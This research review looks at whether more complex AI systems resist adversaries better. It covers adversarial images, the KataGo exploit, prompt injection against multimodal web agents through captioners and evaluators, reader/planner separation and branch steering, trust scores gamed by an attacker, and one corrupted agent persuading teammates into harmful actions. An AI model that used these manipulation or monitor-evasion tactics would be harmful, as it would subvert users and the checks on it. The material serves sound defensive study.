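They hypothesize that thinking helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data, so adversarial training should make later thinking more useful. They tested this on 200 altered photographs, using models that either answered directly or reasoned first. The last two models in the table had to choose from 1,000 answers instead of 30, so their accuracy can't be compared with the others'.

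| Model | Adversarial training | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 38.0% | 44.5% | 6.5 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 56.0% | 65.5% | 9.5 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Heavy | 62.0% | 73.0% | 11.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | None | 13.0% | 18.0% | 5.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision, 90 billion parameters | None | 27.0% | 27.5% | 0.5 |

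Only the two models with adversarial training had statistically significant gains. The two largest models gained the least, so size doesn't explain the pattern. But the differences are small. For example, the first two models' gains differ by only six photographs.

In a second experiment, McDonald and colleagues used a stronger attack, which altered an image step by step with full access to the model. The extra thinking consisted only of repeating an instruction, up to five times, to trust a written description over the image. Giving the instruction five times instead of not at all raised the number of steps needed to fool the heavily trained model from 25 to 63, and the untrained model from 6 to 7. Most of the trained model's improvement came from giving the instruction once, which raised the number to 51.

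The most direct evidence comes from a model that can reason for thousands of tokens. Longer reasoning gave it little protection until McDonald and colleagues adversarially trained the part that processes images. Together, the experiments make the hypothesis plausible for images, though most of the models were small. OpenAI's results with text show that reasoning can also help a model that wasn't specially trained against the attack, at least when it can read the hostile text correctly.

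Adversarial training sometimes makes a model worse at its ordinary work. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a similar loss of accuracy from other ways of protecting image classifiers. One of the best protected systems at the time classified about 84% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 91% for the best unprotected one. But Howe and colleagues found that in the text-sorting tasks, accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved after adversarial training. The loss therefore seems to depend on the task and the method of protection.

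### A superhuman Go program that loses

The board game Go should favour robustness, because one side's gain is the other's loss and a program that plays well has to withstand opponents who are trying to beat it. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search that looks ahead through possible moves. Its thinking time is easy to measure as the number of visits, or search steps, before each move.

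According to the FAR.AI essay, researchers trained an adversary to find KataGo's weaknesses, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the attack still worked at up to 10 million visits, far more than KataGo needs to reach superhuman strength and well above what it uses in most games.

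This doesn't contradict the theorems that require a predictor to be much larger than its target. Those theorems apply when the adversary doesn't know which automaton it faces, whereas these researchers could train against KataGo itself. Their adversary only had to reach positions that KataGo misjudged, so it didn't need to play well in general. The essay mentions that KataGo struggles with positions that require careful counting.

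Enough search would in theory correct any such mistake, because a program that examined every possible continuation would play perfectly. But KataGo's search has to stop early and rely on the network's evaluations. If the network misjudges a whole class of positions, searching further may mean evaluating many more positions of that class with the same error. This would be a common-mode failure, which would explain why so much extra search did not remove the weakness.

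The adversary's methods also worked against two other strong programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. Their developers built and trained them separately, but the programs learned Go in similar ways and apparently ended up with a similar weakness.

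## An AI agent given extra components

KataGo adds a search to its neural network, and developers similarly build web and office agents by adding components to a language model. The main model chooses the actions and tools carry them out. Some agents also have a captioner, which describes pictures in words, or an evaluator, which checks the main model's work. In this section, complexity means the number of these components. Longer reasoning inside one model uses the inputs the model already has, but a new component often has its own inputs, any of which an attacker may be able to exploit.

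Wibowo and Polyzos (2025), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, treat every component as both an added ability and an added way to attack the agent. With self-evaluation, for example, an agent that criticises its own plans can catch mistakes, but an adversary who supplies the criticism can talk the agent out of its precautions. Wibowo and Polyzos argue from the design of such systems, so they can't show which effect is larger.

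### Drawing the agent as a graph

Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), a different team from the Wu and colleagues who tested visible reasoning, measured how adding a component affects an agent under attack in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*. They draw the agent as a graph. Each node is a component, and each link carries one component's output to another. A link's weight, between 0 and 1, is the highest attack success rate that the output it carries could produce, assuming the adversary attacks nothing further down the graph.

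Suppose an adversary alters a picture so that a captioner writes a hostile caption 80% of the time. The link from the captioner to the main model has a weight of 0.8, because a main model that followed every caption would do what the adversary wants 80% of the time. If the actual main model follows only half of the hostile captions, 40% of its actions are hostile. The link that carries those actions has a weight of 0.4, so the main model has halved the adversary's influence.

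Comparing the weights that enter and leave a component therefore shows how much hostile influence it filters out. Adding a component that receives only trusted input usually lowers the weights downstream. But if the adversary can reach the new component, the graph gains another link of weight 1 from the hostile environment, and the weights downstream may rise.

A link that carries nothing during a run counts as zero for that run, so if an evaluator accepts the agent's first attempt 40% of the time, the link that starts a second attempt has a weight of at most 0.6. Each weight depends only on the components before the link, so researchers can reuse it when they change the components after the link.

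### A hostile seller on a shopping site

Wu and colleagues wrote 200 tasks for agents that use a shopping site, a classified-advertisement site and a forum. The adversary is an ordinary user of the site, such as a seller, who can change only their own listing. They might want the agent to report the wrong colour or price, or to add their product to the basket. In most of the tests, they could alter only one picture, which covered less than 5% of the page, and the change was too small for people to notice.

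The researchers chose tasks that an agent could complete when not under attack, and started each run on the page with the hostile picture. The results therefore describe an agent that has already reached the adversary's listing, which puts it in more danger than a typical shopper.

The captioner was itself an added component. Developers include one because captions help agents complete tasks, but the captioner also made the agent much easier to manipulate. The table shows the results with GPT-4o as the main model.

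| How the agent handles pictures | Hostile captions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The main model looks at the page, without captions | – | 10% |
| The main model also writes its own captions | 38% | 19% |
| A separate captioner writes the captions | 92% | 31% |

The separate captioner was a public model, so the adversary could use its weights to design the picture. Without that access, the adversary had to design the picture using other public models and hope it would also work on GPT-4o. The main model ignored about two-thirds of the hostile captions from the separate captioner, but it received so many that the attack still succeeded three times as often as it did without captions.

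### Checkers that the adversary can and cannot reach

Wu and colleagues then added a checker to the agent with the separate captioner. In one version, an evaluator read the record of the agent's first attempt and either accepted it or wrote advice for a second and final attempt. In the other, called tree search, the main model proposed several actions at each step, a second component scored them, and the agent chose one based on the scores.

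The attack succeeded 31% of the time against the agent without a checker. The table shows what happened with each checker.

| What the adversary could reach | With an evaluator | With tree search |
|---|---|---|
| The main model only | 25% | 26% |
| The main model and the checker | 36% | 38% |
| The checker only | 8% | 8% |

Adding a checker made the agent harder to manipulate when the adversary couldn't reach the checker, but easier when the adversary could reach both the checker and the main model. The last row shows that the adversary could also manipulate the agent through the checker alone, since the main model received no hostile input in those runs.

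The evaluator did harm mainly through second attempts. When the adversary couldn't reach the evaluator, it accepted hostile first attempts in 18% of tasks and stopped them in 13%. Second attempts were hostile in another 7%, for a total of 25%. When the adversary could reach the evaluator, it still stopped hostile first attempts in 10% of tasks, but it also rejected some good attempts and sometimes wrote advice that served the adversary. Second attempts then added 15 percentage points to the total. An evaluator of this kind helps only if it stops more hostile attempts than it causes.

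By the same figures, if the evaluator could have rejected an attempt but not ordered another, the attack success rate would have stayed at 21% even when the adversary reached the evaluator. Like a committee member with a veto, it could have blocked actions but not forced them.

Tree search failed in a different way, by making the agent consider actions that the main model rated as unlikely to be right. A manipulated scorer could then give one of those actions the highest score. Wu and colleagues concluded that "the more the agent explores, the more it can be exploited".

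These differences of 5 to 7 points are fairly small. They amount to 10 to 14 tasks out of 200, and two independent samples of 200 tasks could easily differ that much by chance. Using the same tasks throughout reduces the noise, and the two checkers gave the same pattern, so I think the direction is probably right. The evidence that a checker can be an entry point is stronger, because an 8% success rate came from the checker alone.

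The researchers protected a checker from the adversary by giving it an honest caption while the main model received a hostile one. In a real agent, both would normally read the same page through the same captioner, so the adversary would reach both at once. This common-mode failure makes the middle row of the table the most realistic.

### A checker that moves the weak point

Wu and colleagues also tried several simple defences. Telling the main model to ignore hostile instructions didn't help. The attack success rate fell from 31% to 27.5% when another model reworded the text before the main model read it.

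A consistency check worked much better. The agent asked the main model to describe every picture separately and replaced any caption that disagreed with the description. This cut the success rate of the attack on the captioner to nearly zero. However, it required many extra queries, because 70% of the pages had more than ten pictures.

But an adversary who knows about the check can attack the model that performs it. In the earlier tests, hostile pictures could corrupt 38% of GPT-4o's own descriptions. Such an attack on the whole agent could therefore succeed up to 38% of the time, though probably less often, since the main model wouldn't obey every corrupted description. The check removed one entry point and made the agent rely on another that was harder to attack.

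### Newer tests of checkers

GPT-4o, the main model in these experiments, dates from 2024. Newer checkers don't always fail when an adversary writes instructions to them. *ActGuard* (2026) describes a system that audits an agent's actions before they run. The system picks out suspicious passages from the material the agent has read, and a verifier decides whether to hide them from the agent. In one test, the adversary knew about the verifier and added an instruction for it to ignore its rules and call the passage harmless. The attack success rate didn't rise, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before.

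One likely reason is that the verifier received the instruction as part of the text to be judged, separate from its own orders. The test used a direct instruction, so it provides little evidence about an adversary who searches for an input that works on the verifier.

In another test, the adversary repeated the hostile text many times. This didn't raise the attack success rate either, but the agent completed fewer tasks because the extra audits used up its allowed attempts. The system was therefore better at preventing an adversary from steering the agent than from stalling it.

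### Separating reading from acting

A checker lets the main model read hostile text and then tries to catch the consequences. Another approach keeps the text away from every component that chooses actions. In *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) reviewed 85 papers and attributed the insecurity of AI agents to weak isolation between components, which lets a problem in one spread to the rest.

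Simon Willison proposed separating the two jobs in 2023, and Debenedetti and colleagues developed the idea in a system called CaMeL in 2025. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a dentist's address in an email and put it in the calendar. CaMeL works as follows:

1. A planner, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program: find the email, get the address from it, create a calendar entry.
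2. A reader, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and puts the address into the calendar entry without showing it to the planner.

If the email also contains an instruction to forward the user's messages to a stranger, it may manipulate the reader, but the messages won't be forwarded because the program has no forwarding step. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) includes a computer-checked analysis of this kind of design, which concludes that a prompt injection cannot add any action to the plan. The design has more components, but the adversary can reach only those that cannot choose actions.

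The planner also cannot adapt its plan to the email's contents. Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, tested CaMeL on tasks involving office, chat, travel and banking tools. Prompt injection succeeded 41.5% of the time against the undefended agent and never against CaMeL. But CaMeL completed only 30.9% of the tasks, compared with 61.9% for the undefended agent. Hu and colleagues lowered the planner's retry limit from ten to three, and they note that CaMeL's developers reported a completion rate of about 35%.

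Planning blind is even harder for an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, made it possible by having the planner prepare for many situations. For example, the program might close a cookie notice if the reader reports that one is covering the page. The average plan contained about 40 such branches, compared with fewer than four in CaMeL's earlier tasks.

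An undefended agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 of the tasks that a program could score. The separated version solved 31 of these on the first attempt and 62 in at least one of five attempts. Foerster and colleagues' headline figure, that the design retains up to 57% of performance, is based on the five attempts and applies only if something can pick out the successful one. The single-attempt figure of 28% better reflects what a user would experience, although the undefended agent might also fail some of these tasks on a second try.

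Most of this loss in performance probably comes from the planner's limited ability to plan ahead. The separated design solved 65% to 68% of another set of tasks in five attempts with each of three models operating the computer, so the choice of operator hardly mattered. Better planners may therefore reduce the loss without giving up the separation.

### What the reader can still influence

Separation fixes the list of actions the agent can take, but it doesn't protect the information that guides them. In the dentist example, a hostile email can't make the agent forward messages, but it can give the agent a false address. Foerster and colleagues found that their design provides control flow integrity, which protects the list of actions, but not data flow security, which protects the information.

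They demonstrated the gap with an attack they call branch steering. The adversary disguises an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the reader reports that a notice is covering the page. The program then follows its branch for closing cookie notices and clicks the advertisement, which takes the agent to the adversary's website. The planner wrote every step the program took, and the adversary only had to affect which branch it followed.

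The branches in a plan that help an agent recover from accidents also give an adversary more ways to steer it. Foerster and colleagues didn't measure whether plans with more branches were easier to steer, but they argue that an attack becomes harder when the adversary has to falsify several readings in a coordinated way, as redirecting a bank transfer would probably require.

The researchers also tried adding checkers to catch false readings. One compared the reader's report with the web page's underlying code, and another asked a second model to confirm the report. Disguised advertisements got past the first check in one common format, and an advertisement with a specially altered picture got past both. The adversary could reach the checkers as well as the reader because they all examined the same page. The extra model also raised the agent's total token use from 1.9 to 6.6 times that of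 the undefended version.

CaMeL originally had rules about where untrusted information may go, such as a ban on sending it to strangers. Foerster and colleagues left these out because a rule can easily restrict an action like "send email" but can't easily restrict "click here", whose effect depends on what is on the screen.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* labels each piece of information as trusted or untrusted and lets a monitor block actions that use untrusted information. This worked for one plan but failed for another, in which the agent chose a branch based on the reader's answer. The agent's choice could reveal something that an honest reading of the email would not have revealed, even though every labelled value complied with the rules. Such rules therefore also have to cover the choice between branches.

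### A narrow channel between reader and actor

Hu and colleagues' Twin Agent design is a compromise that limits what the model reading untrusted material can tell the model that acts. The reading model can see what the acting model has done so far and may send it a hint of up to 100 or 200 characters about what to do next. A detector blocks hints that look hostile. Hu and colleagues reason that an honest hint can usually be short, whereas text that overrides the latest models tends to be long.

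The table shows their results against fixed attacks. In the bug-fixing tasks, the untrusted material was a stranger's bug report, and the adversary wanted the agent to delete a file or write a secret code into a new one.

| Task | Design | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing | Undefended | 97.0% | 61.2% |
| | Separated, no communication | 0% | 0% |
| | Twin Agent | 0% | 62.5% |
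| Office, chat, travel and banking tools | Undefended | 41.5% | 61.9% |
| | CaMeL | 0% | 30.9% |
| | Twin Agent | 0.1% | 62.9% |

An agent whose actor learns nothing about the bug report is safe from it but cannot fix the bug. Allowing the actor 100 characters of information about the report restored all of the lost performance, at about twice the cost of running the undefended agent. Some losses don't show in the averages. The completion rate fell from 90.5% to 66.7% on the chat tasks, while it rose on the travel and banking tasks.

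Hu and colleagues also tested an adversary who knew the design. This adversary took control of the reader every time and made it pass on a hostile hint. The hint got past the detector at least once in 57 of the 232 tasks, and the actor did what the adversary wanted in 11. In terms of Wu and colleagues' graph, the adversary's influence fell from 1 at the reader to about 0.25 after the detector and 0.05 after the actor. The agent as a whole was much harder to manipulate than the reader alone.

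At the remaining 4.7% success rate, an adversary who files hostile reports about 15 different bugs would succeed at least once about half the time, if the attempts are independent. When Hu and colleagues reran the 11 successful attacks five times each, none succeeded again, so they think the original successes were random. They didn't optimise the attack against the whole system because of the expense, and they offer no formal guarantee like CaMeL's. Longer hints helped the agent complete tasks but also made attacks more successful.

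Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, adds controls between choosing an action and carrying it out. A planner must submit each action in a fixed format, and a separate gate decides whether to allow it. Each approval works only once and only for the exact action the gate examined, so nobody can swap in a different one afterwards. A third component carries out the action and a fourth audits it. In a test with 313 cases, this design reduced the attack success rate from 98.3% to 7.7%, but the gate also refused 11.1% of legitimate actions.

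These figures don't show which design is best. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) warns against comparing results for defences that act at different points in a system, as these do, and the tasks and adversaries also differed. The comparisons within Hu and colleagues' table are more reliable, and they suggest that restricting what passes between components matters more than the number of components.

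### Strong against lies, weak against mazes

The same agent can resist one kind of influence and give in to another. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two attacks. In the first, agents judged whether claims were true after a search that returned false passages among the real ones. In the second, agents followed references from one scientific paper to another, and the adversary had added fake papers whose references led in a circle. An agent could waste a large share of its limited steps there without believing anything false.

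The table shows results for five models from late 2025 and early 2026. The second column gives the share of verdicts that were wrong when half the search results were false, excluding claims on which the agent gave no verdict.

| Main model | Wrong verdicts | Runs that entered the trap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 47% | 99% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 84% |
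| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52% | 71% |

The model that best resisted false content still entered more than half of the traps. Newer models gave fewer wrong verdicts than older ones, but Zhan and colleagues found little improvement in how often agents entered traps. They also trained a statistical model to predict when one kind of attack would succeed, then tested it on the other kind. It scored 0.55 in one direction and 0.58 in the other, where guessing scores 0.5.

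Zhan and colleagues' figures don't support their further claim that resistance to one attack often goes with greater vulnerability to the other. In the table, the two models with the fewest wrong verdicts also entered the fewest traps, and the five older models they tested show a similar pattern. Five models are too few to establish a correlation in either direction. It is safer to conclude that a good result on one test doesn't show that an agent will do well on the other.

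Zhan and colleagues also tested an agent based on an older model, Llama-3. It entered a trap in about 4% of runs, but the rate was this low only because the agent rarely followed any references. When they added an evaluator for the same kind of self-correction that Wu and colleagues had studied, the rate rose to about 10%, because the agent became more active and came across more traps.

When the agent followed references, it entered a trap in 69% of runs with self-correction and 88% of runs without it. The 88% comes from only eight runs, so the improvement is uncertain. If it is real, self-correction made the agent better at avoiding each trap but still led it into more traps overall, because it followed references in more runs.

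## Many agents that influence one another

The components in the previous section mostly passed text along routes that a designer had fixed. In a jury, a market or a team of AI agents, each member also has its own opinion and revises it after hearing from the others. An adversary who gains control of one member may therefore influence others they have never contacted. In this section, complexity means the number of agents in a group and the links between them. The main question is how many agents an adversary must control to sway the rest.

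If the members vote once without talking, the voting rule determines how hard the group is to manipulate. A Byzantine agreement method works as long as the adversary has captured fewer than a third of the members. Neither result covers members who persuade one another before they decide.

### Opinions that pull on each other

In 1990 Noah Friedkin, a sociologist, and Eugene Johnsen, a mathematician, published a simple model of how people in a group change their minds. Each agent has a starting opinion, which we can write as a number between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour). In every round, each agent mixes that starting opinion with what its neighbours currently think:

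new opinion = a × own starting opinion + (1 − a) × average of neighbours' current opinions.

The number a measures the agent's independence. An agent with a = 1 never changes its mind, and an agent with a = 0 ignores its initial opinion and follows the others.

Suppose that everyone in a group of n agents hears everyone else. An adversary has captured one agent, which holds opinion 1 and never moves. The other n − 1 agents are honest and all start at 0, so they always share the same opinion, x. Each of them hears the captured agent and n − 2 honest ones, so x stops changing when

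x = (1 − a) × (1 + (n − 2)x)/(n − 1).

Solving for x gives

x = (1 − a)/(1 + a(n − 2)).

The table shows where the honest agents end up.

| Independence, a | 3 agents | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

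If the honest agents have no independence, one captured agent eventually wins over all of them, however many there are. Nothing pulls them back towards 0, so every round brings them a little closer to 1. This takes longer in a larger group. Ten agents reach 0.69 after ten rounds, while a hundred need 69 rounds to reach 0.5. A large group of followers may therefore be safe if it has to decide quickly, but not if the discussion goes on.

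If agents have even a little independence, larger groups are better protected. When a = 0.2, (n − 1)x stays below (1 − a)/a = 4, so the captured agent's total effect on the others is always less than that of four members changing their minds completely. That is more than enough to win in a group of three but hardly matters in a group of a thousand.

The drawback of this protection is that a large group of independent agents also ignores an agent at 1 who is the only one to have noticed a fire, because the formula is the same for that agent as for a liar. The protection also assumes that the adversary can't affect the starting opinions. If all the agents are copies of one AI model and read the same hostile document, they may all start at 1, and their independence then keeps them there.

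### Shares of attention

The same calculation works for several captured agents. If the adversary has captured c of the n agents, the honest ones settle at

x = (1 − a)c/(c + a(n − 1 − c)).

The adversary can push an honest agent past the halfway point when c/(n − 1) is greater than a/(1 − a). For a = 0.2 the threshold is 0.25, so the adversary needs to capture 3 agents out of 10 or 25 out of 100. For a = 0.5 the threshold is 1, which the adversary can't exceed even by capturing every other agent.

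The fraction c/(n − 1) is the share of attention that each honest agent gives to captured agents. An adversary can also increase that share by getting honest agents to pay more attention to an agent it has already captured. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) compared how a single captured agent's influence changes as the group grows. Its influence shrinks toward zero if the honest agents pay equal attention to everyone, but levels off if it keeps a fixed share of their attention. With a = 0.2, an agent that gets more than a quarter of everyone's attention can pull a group of any size past the halfway point.

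Adding members therefore protects a group only if the new members are somewhat independent and take attention away from the captured member. A hundred-person mailing list gets little protection from its size if one member writes a third of the messages.

### Hubs

Most groups aren't fully connected. In a star, one agent (the hub) talks to all the others (the leaves), which talk only to the hub. Many teams of AI agents have this shape, with a coordinator that hands out tasks and collects results. The table shows the average opinion of the honest agents when a = 0.2 and every agent gives equal weight to each of its neighbours.

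| Position of the captured agent | 3 agents | 10 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Anywhere in a fully connected group | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Leaf of a star | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

In a star network, each leaf hears only the hub, so the size of the group makes no difference when an adversary captures the hub. The star is safer than a fully connected group if the adversary captures a leaf instead, because the hub discounts what that leaf tells it and the other leaves discount what the hub passes on. Abedini and colleagues proved that, in any group of at least three, capturing the hub does the most harm, capturing a member of a fully connected group does less, and capturing a leaf does the least, provided the honest agents have some independence but also listen to others.

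Networks with hubs also respond differently to accidents and attacks, as Albert, Jeong and Barabási found in 2000 when they removed nodes from scale-free networks. A short calculation shows how large the difference can be. In a large network wired at random, a node at the end of a randomly chosen link is more likely to be a hub, because hubs have more links. Let b be the average number of further links that such a node has. The network holds together if b is greater than 1, because each step along a link then leads on to more than one other node. Losing a random fraction f of the nodes multiplies b by 1 − f, so the network falls apart when

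f = 1 − 1/b.

For an evenly wired random network with four links per node on average, b is 4, so it falls apart after losing 75% of its nodes. If instead 99% of the nodes have 2 links and 1% have 202, the average is still four, but b is 102, and a connected core survives until about 99% of the nodes are gone. However, an attacker who removes only the hubs cuts more than half of the other nodes' links. That reduces b to about 0.5, and the network falls apart after losing 1% of its nodes.

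If the hub of a star network is removed, the leaves can no longer coordinate, but they go back to their own starting opinions. An attacker who captures the hub instead can keep influencing the leaves through it.

### Driver nodes

In *Controllability of complex networks*, Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011) asked how many nodes an outsider must drive directly to bring every node in a network to any chosen state. They assumed a linear network, in which each node's next state is a weighted sum of the states of the nodes that point to it. They called the nodes in the smallest sufficient set "driver nodes".

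To count the drivers needed, we pair each node with at most one of the nodes it points to, making as many pairs as possible without letting any node be the target of two. Every node that isn't a target in one of these pairs needs its own driver. In a chain, where each node points to the next, only the first node isn't a target, so one driver is enough. In a star whose hub points to nine leaves, the hub can be paired with only one leaf. That leaves the hub and the other eight leaves, so the outsider must drive nine of the ten nodes. It needs this many because the hub sends every leaf the same signal and can't push one up and another down.

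Liu and colleagues found that the number of driver nodes depends mainly on how links are distributed. Networks with few and unevenly distributed links need the most, and the driver nodes tend not to be hubs. This is compatible with the results above because a manipulator usually needs much less than full control. An adversary can get all nine leaves to hold the same opinion by controlling only the hub. A large number of driver nodes is therefore weak evidence that a group is hard to manipulate.

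The main criticism, made in *Nodal Dynamics, Not Degree Distributions, Determine the Structural Controllability of Complex Networks* (Cowan et al., 2012), is that the model leaves out how a real node's state usually also depends on its own previous state. Once the model includes this, a single input signal is generally enough for full control, however the links are distributed, although the signal may have to enter at several nodes. In the star, leaves that respond at different speeds react differently to the same sequence of signals, so an outsider can in principle bring each leaf to a different state by varying the hub's signal over time. In practice, this may take extremely large or precise signals.

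The criticism is convincing for groups of agents that form opinions, since people and AI agents remember what they thought a moment ago. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt (2025) considers network science a useful basis for modelling how threats spread, but thinks it is unclear how research on complex systems applies to the security of interacting AI agents.

### Testing the opinion model on language models

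Abedini and colleagues tested whether groups of language models follow the Friedkin-Johnsen model. They used six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, in groups of four, six or eight. The agents answered 200 multiple-choice questions, half about common sense and half about which software tool suits a request. They first answered alone, then discussed each question for ten rounds, reporting after each round how likely they thought each option was. The researchers gave one agent in each group a wrong answer and told it to defend that answer and rebut the others.

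The agents never saw the model's equations. The researchers fitted them afterwards to the beliefs the agents had reported, adding a setting for the weight an agent gives to its own current opinion. Depending on the language model and the type of question, the equations accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation in beliefs. When the researchers fitted them only to rounds up to the seventh and predicted the last three, the figure was 77% to 97%.

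The second test is fairer but still quite easy. Abedini and colleagues note that opinions usually settled in fewer than ten rounds, so a forecast of no change after round seven would probably also have done well. The ranking of positions is a better test because the theory predicts it in advance. The researchers took the questions that every agent answered correctly without an attacker, and counted how often an honest agent switched to a wrong answer when an attacker was present. In groups of six, this happened 65% of the time with the attacker at the hub of a star, 33% in a fully connected group and 24% with the attacker at one of the star's leaves. This order matches the theory and held across the six models.

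Increasing the group from four agents to eight generally made the attack less successful, but it helped least when the attacker was at the hub. According to the equations, the honest agents get no benefit in that case. Abedini and colleagues derive a benefit there only because their theoretical measure includes the attacker's own opinion in the average, and that opinion counts for less in a larger group.

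With at most eight agents, the experiment can't confirm what the model predicts for groups of a hundred.

### Making agents stubborn, or choosing whom to trust

If independence protects a group, designers could tell their agents to be stubborn. When Abedini and colleagues added this to the agents' instructions, the attack was generally less successful, especially when they also told the honest agents to be more persuasive. The change helped least with Ministral-3-14B, the smallest model, perhaps because that model had trouble keeping to the role.

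Caution about changing its mind protects an agent less than attachment to its starting opinion does. An agent that gives weight to its current opinion but none to its starting opinion will take longer to agree with a captured agent whose opinion never changes, but it will still end up agreeing. Caution helps more when the agent also gives weight to its starting opinion, because it then affects the agent's final opinion as well as the timing. If an agent puts 20% of its weight on its starting opinion and splits the rest equally between its current opinion and its neighbours', it ends up with the same opinion as if it had put 33% on its starting opinion and the rest on its neighbours'.

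But even without an attacker, stubborn agents find it harder to agree, and a stubborn agent that is mistaken can mislead the group. Abedini and colleagues therefore tried to reduce the attention agents give to unreliable members. The system's owner asked every agent ten warm-up questions with known answers and gave each agent a trust score equal to the square of its accuracy, so an agent that got eight right scored 0.64. The owner then attached these scores to the agents' messages and told the agents to follow high-scoring members rather than the majority.

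An attacker who knows about the warm-up can answer those questions correctly and start lying afterwards. In another version, the owner kept checking the agents' answers on a random 20% of the later questions and adjusted the scores. The table gives the attack success rate for each version.

| Model | No trust scores | Scores, ordinary attacker | Scores, attacker who games the warm-up | Same attacker, with later checks |
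|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

The trust scores worked well against an attacker who didn't know about them, but an attacker who did could manipulate every group much more easily than if there had been no scores. The agents had instructions to follow whoever had the most trust, and an attacker with a perfect warm-up score had more trust than honest agents who had made a mistake or two. GPT-OSS-120B was the hardest model to manipulate without trust scores and the easiest once the attacker had earned a high one.

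Later checks repaired most of the damage, but three of the five models were still easier to manipulate than they had been without trust scores. Abedini and colleagues call this a worst case, since a real attacker may not know which questions are the warm-up. The scheme also needs questions with known answers and an owner who assigns the scores. An adversary who controlled the owner could decide whom every agent listens to.

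### One corrupted agent among specialists

The agents in that experiment only exchanged opinions. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) studies groups whose members can act. Its benchmark, BAD-ACTS, has five teams of agents, one each for planning trips, assisting a user, writing financial articles, writing software and debating a question. The tools are simulated, and only the relevant specialist can use each one. For example, only the messaging agent can send messages.

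The researchers told one agent to keep doing its normal job while persuading the others to take one of 238 harmful actions, such as deleting a user's files or buying something without permission. They left out cases where the corrupted agent could have taken the action itself.

The attack succeeded for between 40% and 82% of the target actions, depending on the model. Nöther and colleagues ran each attack once with each eligible agent as the corrupted one, and counted the target as reached if any run succeeded. The rates therefore apply to an adversary who can choose the best agent to corrupt for each attack, and overstate what an adversary limited to one particular agent would achieve. For example, if a team had four eligible agents and the attack worked 30% of the time through each, independently, at least one of the four runs would succeed 76% of the time.

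More capable models were often easier to manipulate. The rate of successful manipulation was 68% for the smaller of two Llama models and 82% for the larger, and 62% for GPT-4o mini and 76% for GPT-4.1. But the corrupted agent always used the same model as its victims, so the experiment can't show whether more capable victims were more gullible or more capable attackers were more persuasive. Qwen3, which reasons at length before it answers, had the lowest overall rate, at 40%, but it was not safer in every setting. Its rate was 13% in the debates and 95% in travel planning.

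Nöther and colleagues also compared ways of organising a team. For most models, the article-writing team, which has several levels of management, seemed less safe than the personal assistant, which has a central planner, or the debate, in which agents speak in a fixed order. But the teams also had different tasks and tools. The software team has a central planner too, yet the attack on the smaller Llama model succeeded 90% of the time there, compared with 48% for the personal assistant. We therefore can't learn much about structure from the differences between these teams, whereas Abedini and colleagues kept the questions the same and changed only the links.

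Attacks usually succeeded more often through a corrupted agent than through a prompt injection from outside. With the larger Llama model, the success rate was 82% through a corrupted agent, 64% through a hostile instruction added to the user's request, and 31% through one placed in a tool's output. A corrupted agent can adjust its arguments to the conversation, while the injected text was fixed. But the comparison favours the corrupted agent because it counts the best of several positions, and for Qwen3 the three rates were nearly equal.

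Adding a "guardian" agent reduced the attack's success rate by 63% for Mistral, 55% for the larger Llama, 30% for Command-R and 27% for GPT-4.1, without a noticeable loss in the quality of ordinary work. The guardian's only job was to read the messages between agents and stop the whole run if it detected an adversary. But because it reads what the corrupted agent writes, it's another entry point for attacks. An adversary who only wants to stop the work may also be able to make the guardian do so by behaving suspiciously.

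### Errors with and without a coordinator

Many people who build teams of AI agents add a coordinator to catch mistakes. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this works by comparing single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web browsing and software repair, in 260 combinations of model, task and team. The experiment had no adversary, so it measured accidental error, not manipulation.

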